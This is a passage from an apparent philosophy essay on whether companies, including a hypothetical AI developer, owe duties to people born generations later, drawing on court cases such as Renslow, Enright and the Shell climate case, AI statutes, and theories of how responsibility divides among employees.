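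The duty not to harm avoids some of this trouble because it limits what the company may do before anyone weighs competing interests. The operator has to line the landfill properly whether a leak would poison ten people or ten thousand, although the numbers may affect how much it should spend on the lining. A third arena might help to settle that amount, but the future people it was meant to serve could not take part. Union members can vote out an official who misrepresents them, but the residents of 2900 cannot object to what someone says on their behalf today.

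### Attending to the next generations

Esade sets out four ways in which, on Arenas's account, companies might come to care about the next generations:

- Continuity: a company that values its memory and culture needs successors to carry on its projects, so it should leave them the organisation in the best possible state.
- Life stories: people want their working lives to have meant something, and former employees of a fraudulent firm can feel that they lived a lie. So they have an interest in what the company does after they leave.
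- Attachments: employees, customers and investors have children, and would not willingly cooperate with a firm if they knew it was going to hurt them.
- Indirect reciprocity: blood donors give to strangers who can't repay them. Companies have likewise benefited from institutions and public goods that earlier people built, and can repay the debt only by passing something on.

These appeals rely on motives managers really have, unlike appeals to concern for people centuries from now, but they cover different people. A company can take pride in its continuity and still be indifferent to everyone outside it, as a tobacco company might. Attachments extend further, but only to harm that falls on children whose parents deal with the firm and know about the harm, so a company with customers in Ohio that sends its waste to Ghana would face little pressure. Reciprocity covers the most people. An AI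 developer that trained its models on the writing of people long dead can't repay them, and it would be arbitrary to pass the benefit on to only one later generation.

The proposal doesn't cover harms that arrive late. Suppose the chemical company can bury its solvent in steel drums or seal the drums in concrete. The steel drums alone will leak after 60 years and make ten people ill. The concrete will hold for 300 years, but the solvent will then make a thousand people ill, because by then nobody will remember to test the water. A company that considered only the next few generations would choose the concrete.

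A defender could say that concern for the near future also protects the distant future, because each generation will look after the next. This might be true for soil and fisheries, because people can see them getting worse and act. It fails for buried drums, which will look safe to every generation until the last, and it would fail for an undetectable flaw in a model.

Arenas and Rodrigo base their distinction on thick morality, which covers what people owe those they have close ties with, and thin morality, which covers what they owe any human being. Thin morality still forbids poisoning strangers, which suggests an answer. The Israeli philosopher Avner de-Shalit proposed in 1995 that even if we have no duty to benefit remote generations, we must avoid causing them obvious and considerable harm. If Arenas and Rodrigo's approach included this duty, the company would have to reject the concrete,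 or at least pay for permanent markers and monitoring. Their approach is a sensible way to get managers interested, but without this duty it is a poor guide to where managers' obligations end.

### When everyone has left

The main difference between companies and people as holders of long-term duties is that a company can outlast everyone in it, sometimes by centuries. The Hudson's Bay Company, for example, received its charter in 1670 and closed its last shops in 2025.

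The chemical company in the earlier example buried its drums in 2026 and promised to test the wells for a hundred years. By 2056, everyone who worked there in 2026 has left or died. The new finance director wants to stop the testing because nobody now at the company made that promise.

Her argument would excuse too much. If the company had also sold forty-year bonds in 2026, she could not use the same argument to refuse to repay the bondholders, and she would be indignant if a supplier used it against her. The staff changed a few at a time, and each newcomer joined an organisation that already had its procedures, property and debts. If the company is an agent in its own right, the agent that made the promise still exists. An individualist can't say that, but can say that the present owners and managers took over the business with its commitments and may not keep the benefits while dropping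 the commitments. The two views agree about the wells as long as someone holds the assets.

A company may stop being blameworthy before its duty to test ends. By Diamantis's criterion for corporate identity, a company that long ago replaced its careless disposal department may no longer be the one to punish for the drums. But it would be bizarre if replacing the department also ended the duty to test, because the drums will leak no matter who runs it.

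When a company is merged into another, its duty should pass to the company that takes over its business. Kwan (2025), in *Ecological Sustainability*, borrows Janna Thompson's idea of a "temporally trustworthy" agent, which takes on long-term obligations and can pass them to another lasting group if it ceases to exist. Kwan has political communities in mind, but the idea suits companies too. A buyer that takes over the factory, the customers and the bonds should also take over the duty concerning the wells.

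A sale is more complicated, because the seller still exists afterwards. If the company sells the field for a dollar to a firm with no other assets, the buyer ought to test the wells, but the seller must still make sure it does. A father likewise can't end his duty to his children by paying a penniless stranger to take it on. If the buyer is rich and competent and the council agrees, the seller may be free of its promise. But the council can release the seller only on its own behalf. If councillors agree to drop the tests in exchange for a swimming pool, the people who will drink the water in 2126 still have not consented.

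Insolvency is the hardest case for parity. A person can't usually enrich anyone by timing their death, but owners can take profits out of a company for thirty years and let it fail the year before the drums leak, leaving no company to owe anything. The duty must therefore take effect earlier, while the company has money. If a clean-up in 2126 would cost $50 million at today's prices, and safe investments earn 2% a year above inflation, about $7 million paid into an independent trust in 2026 would cover it. A company that pays dividends without setting that money aside is already neglecting its duty, even if its finances look healthy. The AI developer's directors would find this calculation much harder, since nobody knows whether their model has a flaw, let alone what it would cost to repair.

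If nobody set the money aside, other people may have to pay. Schwenkenbecher suggests that present-day agents may need to take on the duties left unmet by polluters that no longer exist. That seems better than leaving the solvent in the water, but it is hard on a competitor that paid for its own clean-up.

### A nation's own descendants

Most people living in Norway in 2126 will be Norwegians, so they will belong to a group that exists today. Kwan derives from this a duty that a people owes to itself. By claiming the right to govern itself into the future, a people commits itself to preserving what self-government depends on, including land healthy enough to live on. The non-identity problem doesn't arise, because the people already exists and remains the same people whoever is born into it. Today's citizens also can't give up the right permanently while the people continues, because that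 would deprive its future members of a say.

The Norwegian people might change so much in a century that they would no longer be the same people. Philosophers disagree about whether a people stays the same through shared political identity, institutions or culture. Kwan argues that the duty holds on any of these accounts, provided the people intends to persist.

A company could have a similar duty to itself, to leave a sound business to its future staff and shareholders. But that duty probably wouldn't cover the woman who drinks from the well in 2126, because she is unlikely ever to work for the chemical company or own a share in it. Its shareholders can also choose to wind it up. Kwan accepts that a people which properly decides to dissolve could use up its resources first without breaching the duty to itself, though it might still have to leave the land habitable for whoever came next.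 Similarly, a company that planned to close in 2050 could use up its resources first, and only a duty to outsiders would forbid this.

A company's duties to most future people are therefore closer to Norway's duties to future Icelanders. A duty Norway owes to itself can't explain why it shouldn't sink toxic waste off Iceland's coast. Norway has to recognise that people outside the group count too, and a company must also recognise this.

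Family businesses fall somewhere in between. *Future family generations as stakeholders in family businesses* examines whether such firms treat the owners' unborn descendants as stakeholders, and describes these descendants as a special case because they are not yet human beings but will be. A winemaker may plant cork oaks, which take decades to yield good cork, for a granddaughter not yet conceived, and still let his fungicide run into the stream that supplies the next village.

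## Has the law held companies responsible to people born later?

If the winemaker's fungicide gets into the next village's water and injures a child conceived ten years later, a court may have to decide whether he owed that child anything. Judges have heard similar cases, some of them brought against companies.

Legal duties can differ from moral ones. American courts once enforced a duty to return escaped slaves, and they generally impose no duty to rescue a drowning stranger, even on someone with a boat and a rope. But court cases can test whether a duty to people born later is workable, because judges have to decide who may claim under it and where it ends, which philosophers can leave vague.

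### A transfusion eight years before a birth

The alleged facts of *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (Supreme Court of Illinois, 1977) begin in October 1965, when a hospital twice gave Rh-positive blood to Emma Renslow, a 13-year-old girl whose blood was Rh-negative. The mistake sensitised her blood and put any Rh-positive baby she later carried at high risk. The hospital allegedly discovered its mistake but told neither her nor her family. She found out in December 1973, from a routine test during pregnancy. Doctors induced the birth early and had to replace all of the baby's blood. According to the complaint, her daughter Leah has permanent damage to her brain, nervous system and other organs.

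The trial judge dismissed Leah's claim because she had not yet been conceived in 1965. The Supreme Court of Illinois voted four to three to let it go ahead. The judges had to assume that the allegations were true, so they decided only that a child in Leah's position could sue, not whether the hospital had been negligent.

The majority thought that if a hospital gave the wrong blood to a woman who was a week pregnant and didn't know it, her child could sue. They found it illogical that the hospital should owe the child nothing if it made the same mistake shortly before conception. They also pointed out that Illinois courts had long recognised duties to people "unknown and remote in time and place".

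Justice Dooley, who agreed with the result, borrowed an example from an earlier federal case. If no one could be liable for carelessness before a child's conception, a baby poisoned by food that a factory made before the baby was conceived would have no remedy. Dooley argued that a right to sue arises when the injury happens, however long ago the careless act was. This is close to the philosophers' reply that people born in 2100 will have rights once they exist.

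Earl, who thinks we can have duties only to people who exist now, could accept the decision without changing his view. The majority described a legal duty as a summary of the policy reasons for protecting someone, so he could say that they chose to compensate Leah without showing that anybody owed her anything in 1965. They also compared her with a healthy Leah and did not consider the non-identity problem, which raises the question of whether a different past would have produced a different child. But the case does count against the claim that a duty to someone not yet conceived makes no sense in practice, because the majority could say who would owe it, to whom, and what would breach it.

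The case is less informative about whether the hospital was a moral agent. Leah sued both the hospital, listed as "a corporation" in the Appellate Court of Illinois' *Renslow v. Mennonite Hospital* (1976), and the director of its laboratories, Hans Stroink. American courts usually make a company pay for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, even if the company itself did nothing wrong. An individualist can accept that rule as a sensible way of compensating victims, much as Strudler does.

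The hospital's lawyers warned of endless liability. After a nuclear accident, for example, genetic damage might pass down a family, and each generation could sue the same company. The majority replied that Leah was not a remote descendant and that her kind of injury would not pass to later generations. They trusted later judges to draw "rational distinctions" when a harder case arrived. Chief Justice Ward, dissenting, called that assurance "simply a placebo". Justice Underwood, also dissenting, worried that lawsuits could be filed 50 or 60 years after the event and that insurers would have no way to measure the risk.

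### The granddaughter who could not sue

New York's highest court heard the harder case, *Enright v. Eli Lilly*, in 1991. The case concerned DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to millions of pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. About 300 manufacturers produced it between 1947 and 1971, when the Food and Drug Administration banned its use in pregnancy after studies linked it to a rare cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it.

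A court dismissed Karen Enright's claim against the manufacturers of DES, a drug her grandmother took in 1959, by five votes to one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Granddaughter of DES Victim Cannot Sue* (1991). Karen's mother, Patricia, was born in 1960 with what the family said were deformities of her reproductive system. Patricia had several miscarriages before Karen was born prematurely in 1981, with cerebral palsy. Patricia's own claim against the manufacturers could continue.

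Chief Judge Wachtler, writing for the majority, gave several reasons for stopping there:

- Any limit further out would be arbitrary. The effects of DES might continue for generations, and courts have to keep liability manageable.
- The manufacturers already had good reason to be careful, because everyone exposed to the drug could sue them, including those exposed in the womb. The Food and Drug Administration also had the main responsibility for making drugs safe.
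- Too much liability might discourage research or keep useful drugs off the market, and a duty to generations not yet conceived would make this danger worse.
- The same court had already refused a similar claim in 1981, in *Albala v. City of New York*, where a botched abortion had injured a woman who gave birth to a brain-damaged child four years later.

The earlier refusal in *Albala* means that New York's limit on liability has little to do with the number of generations. The plaintiff there was the patient's own child and still lost, so Leah Renslow would probably have lost in New York too. Wachtler distinguished Patricia, who had been exposed to the drug herself, from Karen, who was injured only because the drug had injured her mother's body. The Ohio Supreme Court reached the same result in another DES case, *Grover v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1992).

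These reasons concern cost, incentives and the ability of courts to cope, and none of them implies that nobody can owe anything to a person not yet conceived. The argument about incentives is the easiest to question. Suppose a drug injures 1,000 daughters and 500 granddaughters, and each injury costs $1 million. The harm comes to $1.5 billion, but a manufacturer liable only to the daughters pays $1 billion. If it expects to earn $1.2 billion from the drug before paying claims, it will profit from selling it. Wachtler said that the people who could sue were a class in proportion to the risk the manufacturers had created, but that is true only if the risk excludes the granddaughters' injuries.

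His worry about useful drugs is stronger. A company that fears claims from an unknown number of future generations might abandon a medicine that would have saved far more people than it hurt, including people born later. But this supports capping or sharing the cost, for instance through a public compensation fund, at least as much as it supports leaving Karen with nothing. Judge Hancock, the only dissenter, added that the companies had stopped selling DES for use in pregnancy a generation earlier, so refusing her a remedy could not affect that decision. He thought legislators should decide where to draw the line.

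If the AI developer's flawed model is still running a town's water supply in 2126 and the water makes a woman ill, she will have been exposed to the product's effects herself. That makes her more like Dooley's poisoned baby than like Karen, and Wachtler's line would not obviously exclude her. If the water damaged her womb and her daughter was born prematurely as a result, the daughter would be in Karen's position.

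The woman would also have to find the company, or whoever had taken over its debts, and prove what went wrong a century earlier. Many legislatures also cut off claims after a fixed time. The European Union's product liability directive of 2024, which covers software, generally ends claims ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if a physical injury was slow to appear. From 2052, nobody could bring a claim under the directive over a model released in 2027, unless the developer had substantially changed it after release. Most of the people in the running example would be born too late to use the directive.

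### Shell and the future residents of the Netherlands

Leah and Karen sued after they were hurt, but environmental groups in the Netherlands went to court on behalf of future people before the harm had happened. Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, argued that Shell's emissions, including those from customers burning its fuel, breached an unwritten standard of care in Dutch civil law.

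The Hague District Court (2021) agreed, and ordered Royal Dutch Shell to use its "corporate policy" to cut the group's net carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. Nobody had to prove that a particular director or engineer had been careless, so the case fits collectivism better than the hospital's liability does. An individualist can still read the order as an instruction to whoever sets Shell's policy.

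People not yet born cannot sue, but Dutch law lets associations sue to protect interests that many people share. Milieudefensie's *Verdict Climatecase Shell*, an English text of the judgment, quotes the association's articles, under which it works for the environment "for current and future generations". The law firm White & Case's *Milieudefensie et al v. Shell* reports that the court let six groups proceed, but only on behalf of current and future generations of Dutch residents. The groups could therefore represent someone born in Rotterdam in 2090 but not someone living in Dhaka in 2021. This limit on representation does not mean that Shell owes nothing to people in Bangladesh.

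The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. The judges still found that human rights and the standard of care oblige Shell to reduce its emissions, according to the law firm Stibbe's *No reduction order for Shell on appeal*. They would not order a 45% cut because they could not settle on a precise percentage for one company (Insurance Journal, 2026). Milieudefensie's own summary of the ruling adds that the court upheld the group's right to act for present and future generations in the Netherlands, and that a company may have to cut its emissions by more than existing regulations require.

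Shell won the appeal, but the international lawyer Nollkaemper, in *Lessons of a Landmark Lost*, warns against reading the judgment as an authoritative ruling that companies have no obligation to reduce emissions. Milieudefensie thinks an obligation without a target constrains companies too little, and it is partly right. A company that planned no cuts could hardly claim to meet the obligation, but one that planned modest cuts would be hard to challenge. An AI developer's duty to test its models carefully has the same weakness, because nobody can say exactly how much testing the developer owes to people living in 2100.

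Milieudefensie took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard it on 22 May 2026. Shell (2026) says the court will decide whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. Milieudefensie (2026) says there is a solid legal basis for imposing a specific percentage cut in emissions. Chambers (2026) expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027, according to its guide for lawyers, *Climate Change Regulation 2026*. Clark (2026) reports in *Dutch Supreme Court to decide Shell's duty to slash emissions* that people have billed the case as the first in which a country's top court will consider a company's responsibility to curb emissions.

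The case is limited evidence about duties to future people, whatever the Supreme Court decides. Cutting emissions by 2030 would also protect millions of Dutch people who are already alive, and their interests alone might have been enough to support the claim. A case about a harm that could not begin before 2100 would be a much better test of whether the law recognizes such duties.

### Principles that do not bind

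The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of human rights experts adopted in February 2023, state that human rights are not limited to people alive now. They call on governments to stop businesses from violating the rights of future generations, and on businesses to respect those rights. For an AI developer, respecting those rights would presumably include looking for long-term dangers before a release.

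The Maastricht Principles are not a treaty, and a company does not break the law merely by ignoring them. They claim to clarify existing human rights law, but governments and courts are free to disagree. According to Milieudefensie's summary, however, the Dutch appeal judges used human rights and non-binding international standards to interpret Shell's duty of care. A future court could use the Principles in a similar way.

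### Whom the AI statutes protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

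That definition doesn't require the 50 people to be alive when the developer releases the model, so it could cover people born later. But it fits the running example badly, because a flaw that slowly makes people ill in forty towns may involve no single incident, and a faulty water system is not obviously on the list.

The act sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation of these rules, but only California's attorney general can seek them. Injured people cannot, no matter when they were born, though they may be able to sue for negligence. Employees who report dangers have separate protections. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on the state's attorney general for enforcement.

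The EU's AI Act has broader aims, including protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including foreseeable harm to public health or to society as a whole. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine developers that neglect them. The act also refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose preamble says that enjoying those rights brings duties to future generations, but the preamble doesn't give people born later a legal claim against a company.

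None of these three laws names future people as the ones a developer owes duties to. The duties are more like undirected ones, which a public official can enforce without waiting for a victim. This is an advantage for people born in 2100, because an attorney general can act in 2027, while the developer still has money and can correct its model. But attorneys general in California and New York answer to living voters, who may prefer cheap medical care now to safer water later.

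Illinois had a partial remedy for this problem by 1977, when Dooley noted that the state's courts could appoint a guardian to protect the interests of people not yet born if a family's property was at stake. A guardian could therefore represent a great-grandchild's interest in a possible share of a farm before she was conceived, but SB 53 provides no such representative for her interest in safe water.

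## How much of a company's obligation falls on each person who works there?

Suppose the AI developer owes the people of 2100 another year of testing before it releases its model. One of its testers can say that this is the company's obligation and she is only an employee. If an individualist replies that only the people in a company have obligations, she can say that her part in a thousand-person project is too small to matter. On either argument she owes almost nothing, and all her colleagues can argue the same way.

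### Many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or by blaming everyone together, and he thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official had knowingly and freely helped to cause the outcome.

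Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. Teams that never meet write different parts of a program, which depends on other companies' software and runs on hardware that somebody else designed. She thought programmers made the problem worse by treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured cancer patients with massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its manufacturer insisted that overdoses were impossible until a hospital physicist in Tyler, Texas, reproduced the fault. He had not built the machine and was not to blame, but he was in a position to find out what was wrong.

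Dennis Thompson returned to the subject decades later in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), where he argued that we can trace far more responsibility to individuals than people usually suppose. But he thought that a disaster such as a large oil spill would still leave a responsibility gap. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call claims of such gaps "too quick". They distinguish a true gap, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. If a model fails in a hospital, one person may have missed the flaw, another may have cut the testing time and a third may have told the hospital that the model was safe. Each would then be responsible for part of the failure, though none would be responsible for all of it.

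### Four ways to measure a share

Suppose a team of 1,000 people builds a product that harms a million people. If we divide the harm equally among the team, each member is responsible for harm to 1,000 people.

Parfit thought equal division was a mistake. In one of his examples, retold in the magazine Philosophy Now, a hundred people will die unless you and three others all join a rescue, but you could save fifty people elsewhere by yourself. Your equal share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so going elsewhere looks better, even though a hundred people would die and only fifty would be saved. Equal division can also make it look better to join a rescue that doesn't need you. If four rescuers have already arrived and need no help, joining them gives you a share of 20 lives but saves nobody, and you would do better to save ten people elsewhere.

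Equal division would also let a company reduce each employee's responsibility by hiring more staff. If another 1,000 people joined the project, each person's share would fall to 500 victims, even though the original team had done the same work.

Perhaps we should ask instead whether the harm would have happened without a particular person. If the product needed a working part from every member of the team, each of them could have prevented all one million injuries, so by this test each is responsible for all of them. These responsibilities can add up to more than the harm, since two parents who leave a toddler alone in the house are not each half to blame. The test gives a much stranger result when a group votes by a wide majority because, as List points out, no single voter is pivotal. If the team votes 600 to 400 to release the product, any one of the 600 could have switched sides and the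 release would still have passed by 599 to 401. By this test nobody is responsible, even though 600 people knowingly voted for the release.

List suggests a subtler criterion, which lawyers know as the NESS test. A person contributes to an outcome if her action was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient to produce it. Any 501 of the 600 yes votes were enough to approve the release, but would not have been with one fewer. Every yes voter belongs to some set like this, so all 600 contributed, and the 400 who voted no did not.

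The NESS test shows who contributed but not how much. It also counts a great many people as contributors. Even the canteen cook's work may have been a necessary element of some sufficient set, because the engineers needed lunch. List means only contributions that people make voluntarily and knowingly, which excludes a cook who knew nothing about the product.

An employee who is still deciding what to do can consider the expected effect of her choice. If she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of determining the outcome and a million people are at risk, her decision affects 1,000 people on average. This matches her equal share only by coincidence. If her chance were 1 in 100,000, the figure would be ten, however many colleagues she had.

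Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, defended this reasoning against philosophers who wanted to ignore very small chances. A voter in an American presidential election might have had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding the result, which would affect 200 million Americans. Her vote was worth casting if the better candidate would bring the average American a benefit more than half as great as the burden of voting. Parfit also argued that hardly anyone would call it irrational for a nuclear engineer to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, even though it may be irrational to think about the same chance of killing one person.

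The chance that one person's work makes the difference depends on what everyone else does. Suppose a hidden flaw will harm a million people unless somebody finds it, and anyone who spends a day looking has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If only one tester looks, her day prevents 1,000 injuries on average. If her 999 colleagues also look, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will find the flaw, so her day prevents only about 368 more injuries on average.

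Dilution of responsibility, the claim that each person's obligation really is smaller when more people share it, is therefore partly true. But in this case the obligation falls by less than two-thirds, not to a thousandth of what it was, and only if the others actually look. Psychologists have run experiments on a separate question, how much less responsible people feel when others could also act.

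Some contributions are certain to have an effect, but one too small for anybody to notice. In his letter, Parfit describes wounded men in a desert and donors who each have a pint of water. Much of the water would evaporate if the donors carried their pints separately, so they pour them into a cart, and each pint gives each man a single drop. If unnoticeable benefits counted for nothing, every donor would have wasted her water. Shrader-Frechette (1987), who had the victims of Chernobyl and Bhopal in mind, agrees that we should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people, but finds Parfit's three main arguments for this highly questionable. The conclusion seems safer than the arguments. For example, an engineer whose shortcut delays a million patients by one second each causes more than eleven days of delay in total.

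| Test | What one member of the team answers for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1,000 victims | The share shrinks whenever the company hires |
| Being pivotal | Nobody if the others were enough, everybody if they were not | Can excuse everyone who supported a popular decision |
| NESS | A contribution of no particular size | Includes minor contributors, and ranks nobody |
| Expected effect | 1,000 victims, if her chance of being decisive is 1 in 1,000 | The chance is hard to estimate and does not settle blame afterwards |

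Expected effect is the best guide for a tester deciding in 2026 whether to spend another day testing. It is a poor guide to blame, because it depends on what she could foresee rather than what she later did. The NESS test is more useful afterwards, for working out who was involved. Both apply whether or not the company is an agent, so collectivists and individualists can use them.

### Taking part

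Christopher Kutz thinks a person can be accountable for a harm even if she made no difference to it. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single airman affected the number of deaths. According to Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Kutz concludes that anyone who deliberately joins in a group's wrongdoing has to answer for what the others do as well as for her own part. On this view, each airman has a lasting moral connection to the firestorm that someone at home in Iowa does not have. He should respond with regret, remembrance and self-scrutiny, and perhaps by working towards peace with Germany after the war. There would be something wrong with an airman who said he didn't care what had happened because his own bombs had changed nothing.

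In *Complicitous Accountability*, Kutz treats intentional participation as a threshold for some form of accountability. This leaves open how much each participant owes. A pilot and a mechanic, for example, may owe different amounts.

Unlike the airmen, who meant to burn a city, the AI developer's engineers mean to build a useful model. Lawson (2013) would extend Kutz's principle to anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm. That probably includes an engineer who read the report about the flaw and kept working towards the release. It excludes a colleague who never saw the report, unless she deliberately avoided it. Dennis Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent.

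Many people outside the company also participate knowingly. A hospital does if it reads the same report and buys the model anyway. Counting the hospital doesn't seem absurd, but it shows that the concept of complicity is more useful for identifying who is involved than for deciding what each of them should do next.

### What each job requires

Stephanie Collins starts from the organisation's duty instead of the harm. If an organisation has a duty, its members have duties to use their roles to help fulfil it. A review of her book *Group Duties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a group rescuing someone from drowning. A poor swimmer might have the job of calling the emergency services, and nobody needs to work out what fraction of the rescue that call represents.

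In *Beyond Individualism*, Collins applies the idea to citizens of rich and powerful states, who should help put right their state's past wrongs and get it to fulfil more of its duties. The same reasoning applies to the finance director who wanted to stop testing the wells in 2056. She did not bury the drums, but she controls the budget, so it is her job to keep paying for the tests.

List describes three roles that can make a person responsible for what a group does, if she plays them knowingly and voluntarily. Managers and representatives carry out the group's decisions. Directors, shareholders and sometimes regulators authorise them. Founders and policymakers design the organisation. One person can play several of these roles, and List sees no reason why the responsibility of all the people in these roles should add up to the group's.

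Suppose the engineers estimate a 1% chance of the flaw, which would harm a million people. Releasing the model now would then harm 10,000 people on average. A researcher who helped produce that estimate cannot delay the release herself, but she owes the company an honest report that a director without technical training can understand. She must not sign a statement she believes is false. If her manager removes the estimate from the summary, she should raise it with someone more senior, though she isn't obliged to succeed, just as the poor swimmer isn't obliged to reach the drowning man.

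Her manager decides how much time the tests get and what is reported to senior staff. Dennis Thompson argues that an executive is responsible for a mistake if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if she didn't foresee that particular one. Such mistakes are likely when staff have strong incentives to finish fast, so a manager who pays a bonus for meeting the release date can't plead ignorance if somebody skips a test. She must also give reviewers a real chance to object. Buddeberg (2026) similarly argues in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that people who supervise AI systems can take responsibility for a system's proposals only if they understand the proposals and have enough time to review them properly.

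A director can do more than either. If each of the other eight directors is as likely to vote for the release as against it, they have a 27% chance of splitting evenly and leaving the decision to her, so her vote affects about 2,700 victims on average. If she knows that six colleagues have already decided on release, her vote affects nobody, but she can still try to persuade them before the meeting. If she loses, the company's duty to the people of 2100 gives her a reason to press for monitoring and for money to repair the damage.

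Directors also share responsibility for how the company makes decisions. Dennis Thompson recommends appointing specific people to find faults in an organisation's structure and get them corrected, so that everyone knows whom to blame if this isn't done. These overseers need to be independent, but they also need to know the organisation well, which usually comes from working closely with the people they oversee. Thompson admits it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more people.

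An investor's obligation depends on how much influence she has. A fund that leads a new round of investment can make its money conditional on a year of testing. Somebody whose pension includes a few dollars' worth of the company's shares can do little, and selling them only passes them to someone else, but she might still profit from the early release. The legal philosopher John Gardner thinks multinationals that benefit from cheap infrastructure a country built with slave labour arguably commit a wrong that compounds the original one, although he warns that calling this complicity can be misleading. If the comparison holds, large investors who gain from a reckless release have a stronger duty than other people to help pay to repair the damage.

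### Three replies from the staff

According to Buddeberg, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that basing responsibility on individual liability let people avoid it by saying that they didn't know enough, that their employer was responsible or that they were powerless. Staff at AI developers can offer better defences than these.

One excuse is that someone else would do the job anyway. Dennis Thompson objects that if this excuses one person, it also excuses every replacement, so nobody is responsible. His objection works well against someone who wants to avoid blame, but less well against an engineer who is deciding whether to resign. Suppose she supports her parents, and an equally skilled candidate would immediately replace her and do exactly the same work. Resigning would hurt her family financially without protecting anyone living in 2100.

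One of Parfit's principles helps to separate the good uses of this reply from the bad ones. Suppose Sam is about to shoot a man whom nobody can save, and Jane shoots the man first because it is the only way to save somebody else. By Parfit's principle, only Sam acts wrongly. But if Jane would have shot him whatever Sam was doing, they both do. An engineer who took the job only to keep out a more careless candidate resembles Jane in the first version. One who wanted it anyway, and thought of the other candidate later, does not. It is also rare for a replacement to be identical. AI developers pay experienced researchers very large salaries, which would be odd if anyone could do the work. (The companies make a similar argument about their rivals.)

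A stronger reply is that an employee does more good by staying. She sees test results that outsiders don't, knows which director is wavering and can object before a decision is made. If delaying the release would prevent 10,000 injuries, and she has a 2% chance of getting it delayed by staying but a 1% chance by resigning in public, then staying prevents 100 more injuries on average. The company may also become more dangerous if all its most scrupulous staff leave.

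But that sum leaves out the rest of her work. If she spends four days in five making the model more capable, she may bring the release forward by more than her objections delay it. Her salary and shares also give her a reason to overestimate her influence. It would help if, when she joined, she wrote down what would make her leave and showed it to a friend outside the company. She also can't easily combine this reply with the one about her replacement, because if somebody else would do the job in just the same way, she is not doing more good inside than they would.

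"I only work on safety" is a good defence for a safety researcher if the developer would release its model whatever she did. By making the model less dangerous, she helps the people of 2100, and she is no more complicit in the harm it does than a fire inspector is in fires. But if the company can't release the model without a safety report, her report is a necessary element of what makes the release possible, so under the NESS test she is a cause of the release, as the engineers are. She may still be right to write the report, but she has to be willing to say that the model isn't ready. Safety work can also make products more attractive. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, which was part of what turned language models into popular chatbots.

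### Leaving, warning and reporting

Several staff at AI companies have resigned and publicly explained why. In January 2025 Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, announced that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in his public resignation letter in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month over its advertising plans. She wrote in the *New York Times* that she had once believed she could help the company get ahead of the problems AI would cause, but she had in effect decided that trying to do good from inside wasn't working.

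Resignations like these show that informed people are worried, and they are more credible than a press release because the people who resign give something up. But a general warning gives outsiders little to check. A regulator can do more with a report that a particular team skipped a particular test, and confidentiality agreements tend to cover exactly that kind of detail. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Staff can also speak together, as AI employees did in an open letter in July 2026, which makes it harder to single anyone out for punishment.

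Richard De George, who denied that future generations can have rights now, also wrote about when engineers should blow the whistle. He thought an employee may go public if the company's product threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has tried the company's other internal channels. She is obliged to do so only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think going public will work. By that standard, the tester in the running example may speak out but probably doesn't have to, because nobody can yet demonstrate the flaw. The standard seems too lenient when the people at risk are not yet born. The people of 2100 can't discover a danger and complain about it now, as customers might, so they depend entirely on somebody speaking up for them in 2026.

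California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes speaking up less risky for some staff. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report dangers or using contracts to silence them, but it covers only employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. She can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to a newspaper. Other employees have to rely on laws that mostly protect reports of lawbreaking, which may not cover someone who reports a reckless but legal release.

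The tester works on risk, so she is the kind of employee the act covers. But a flaw that causes harm slowly may fall outside the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. She would have a stronger case if the company had also published a false account of its tests, because that could breach the act itself.

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports, tell the employee each month what they are doing about her report, and share reports with the directors at least once a quarter, excluding any director a report accuses. If the tester's warning reaches the board this way, the directors can still release the model, but they can't later claim they didn't know about the warning.

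## Do people in groups neglect others, and future people, more than individuals do?

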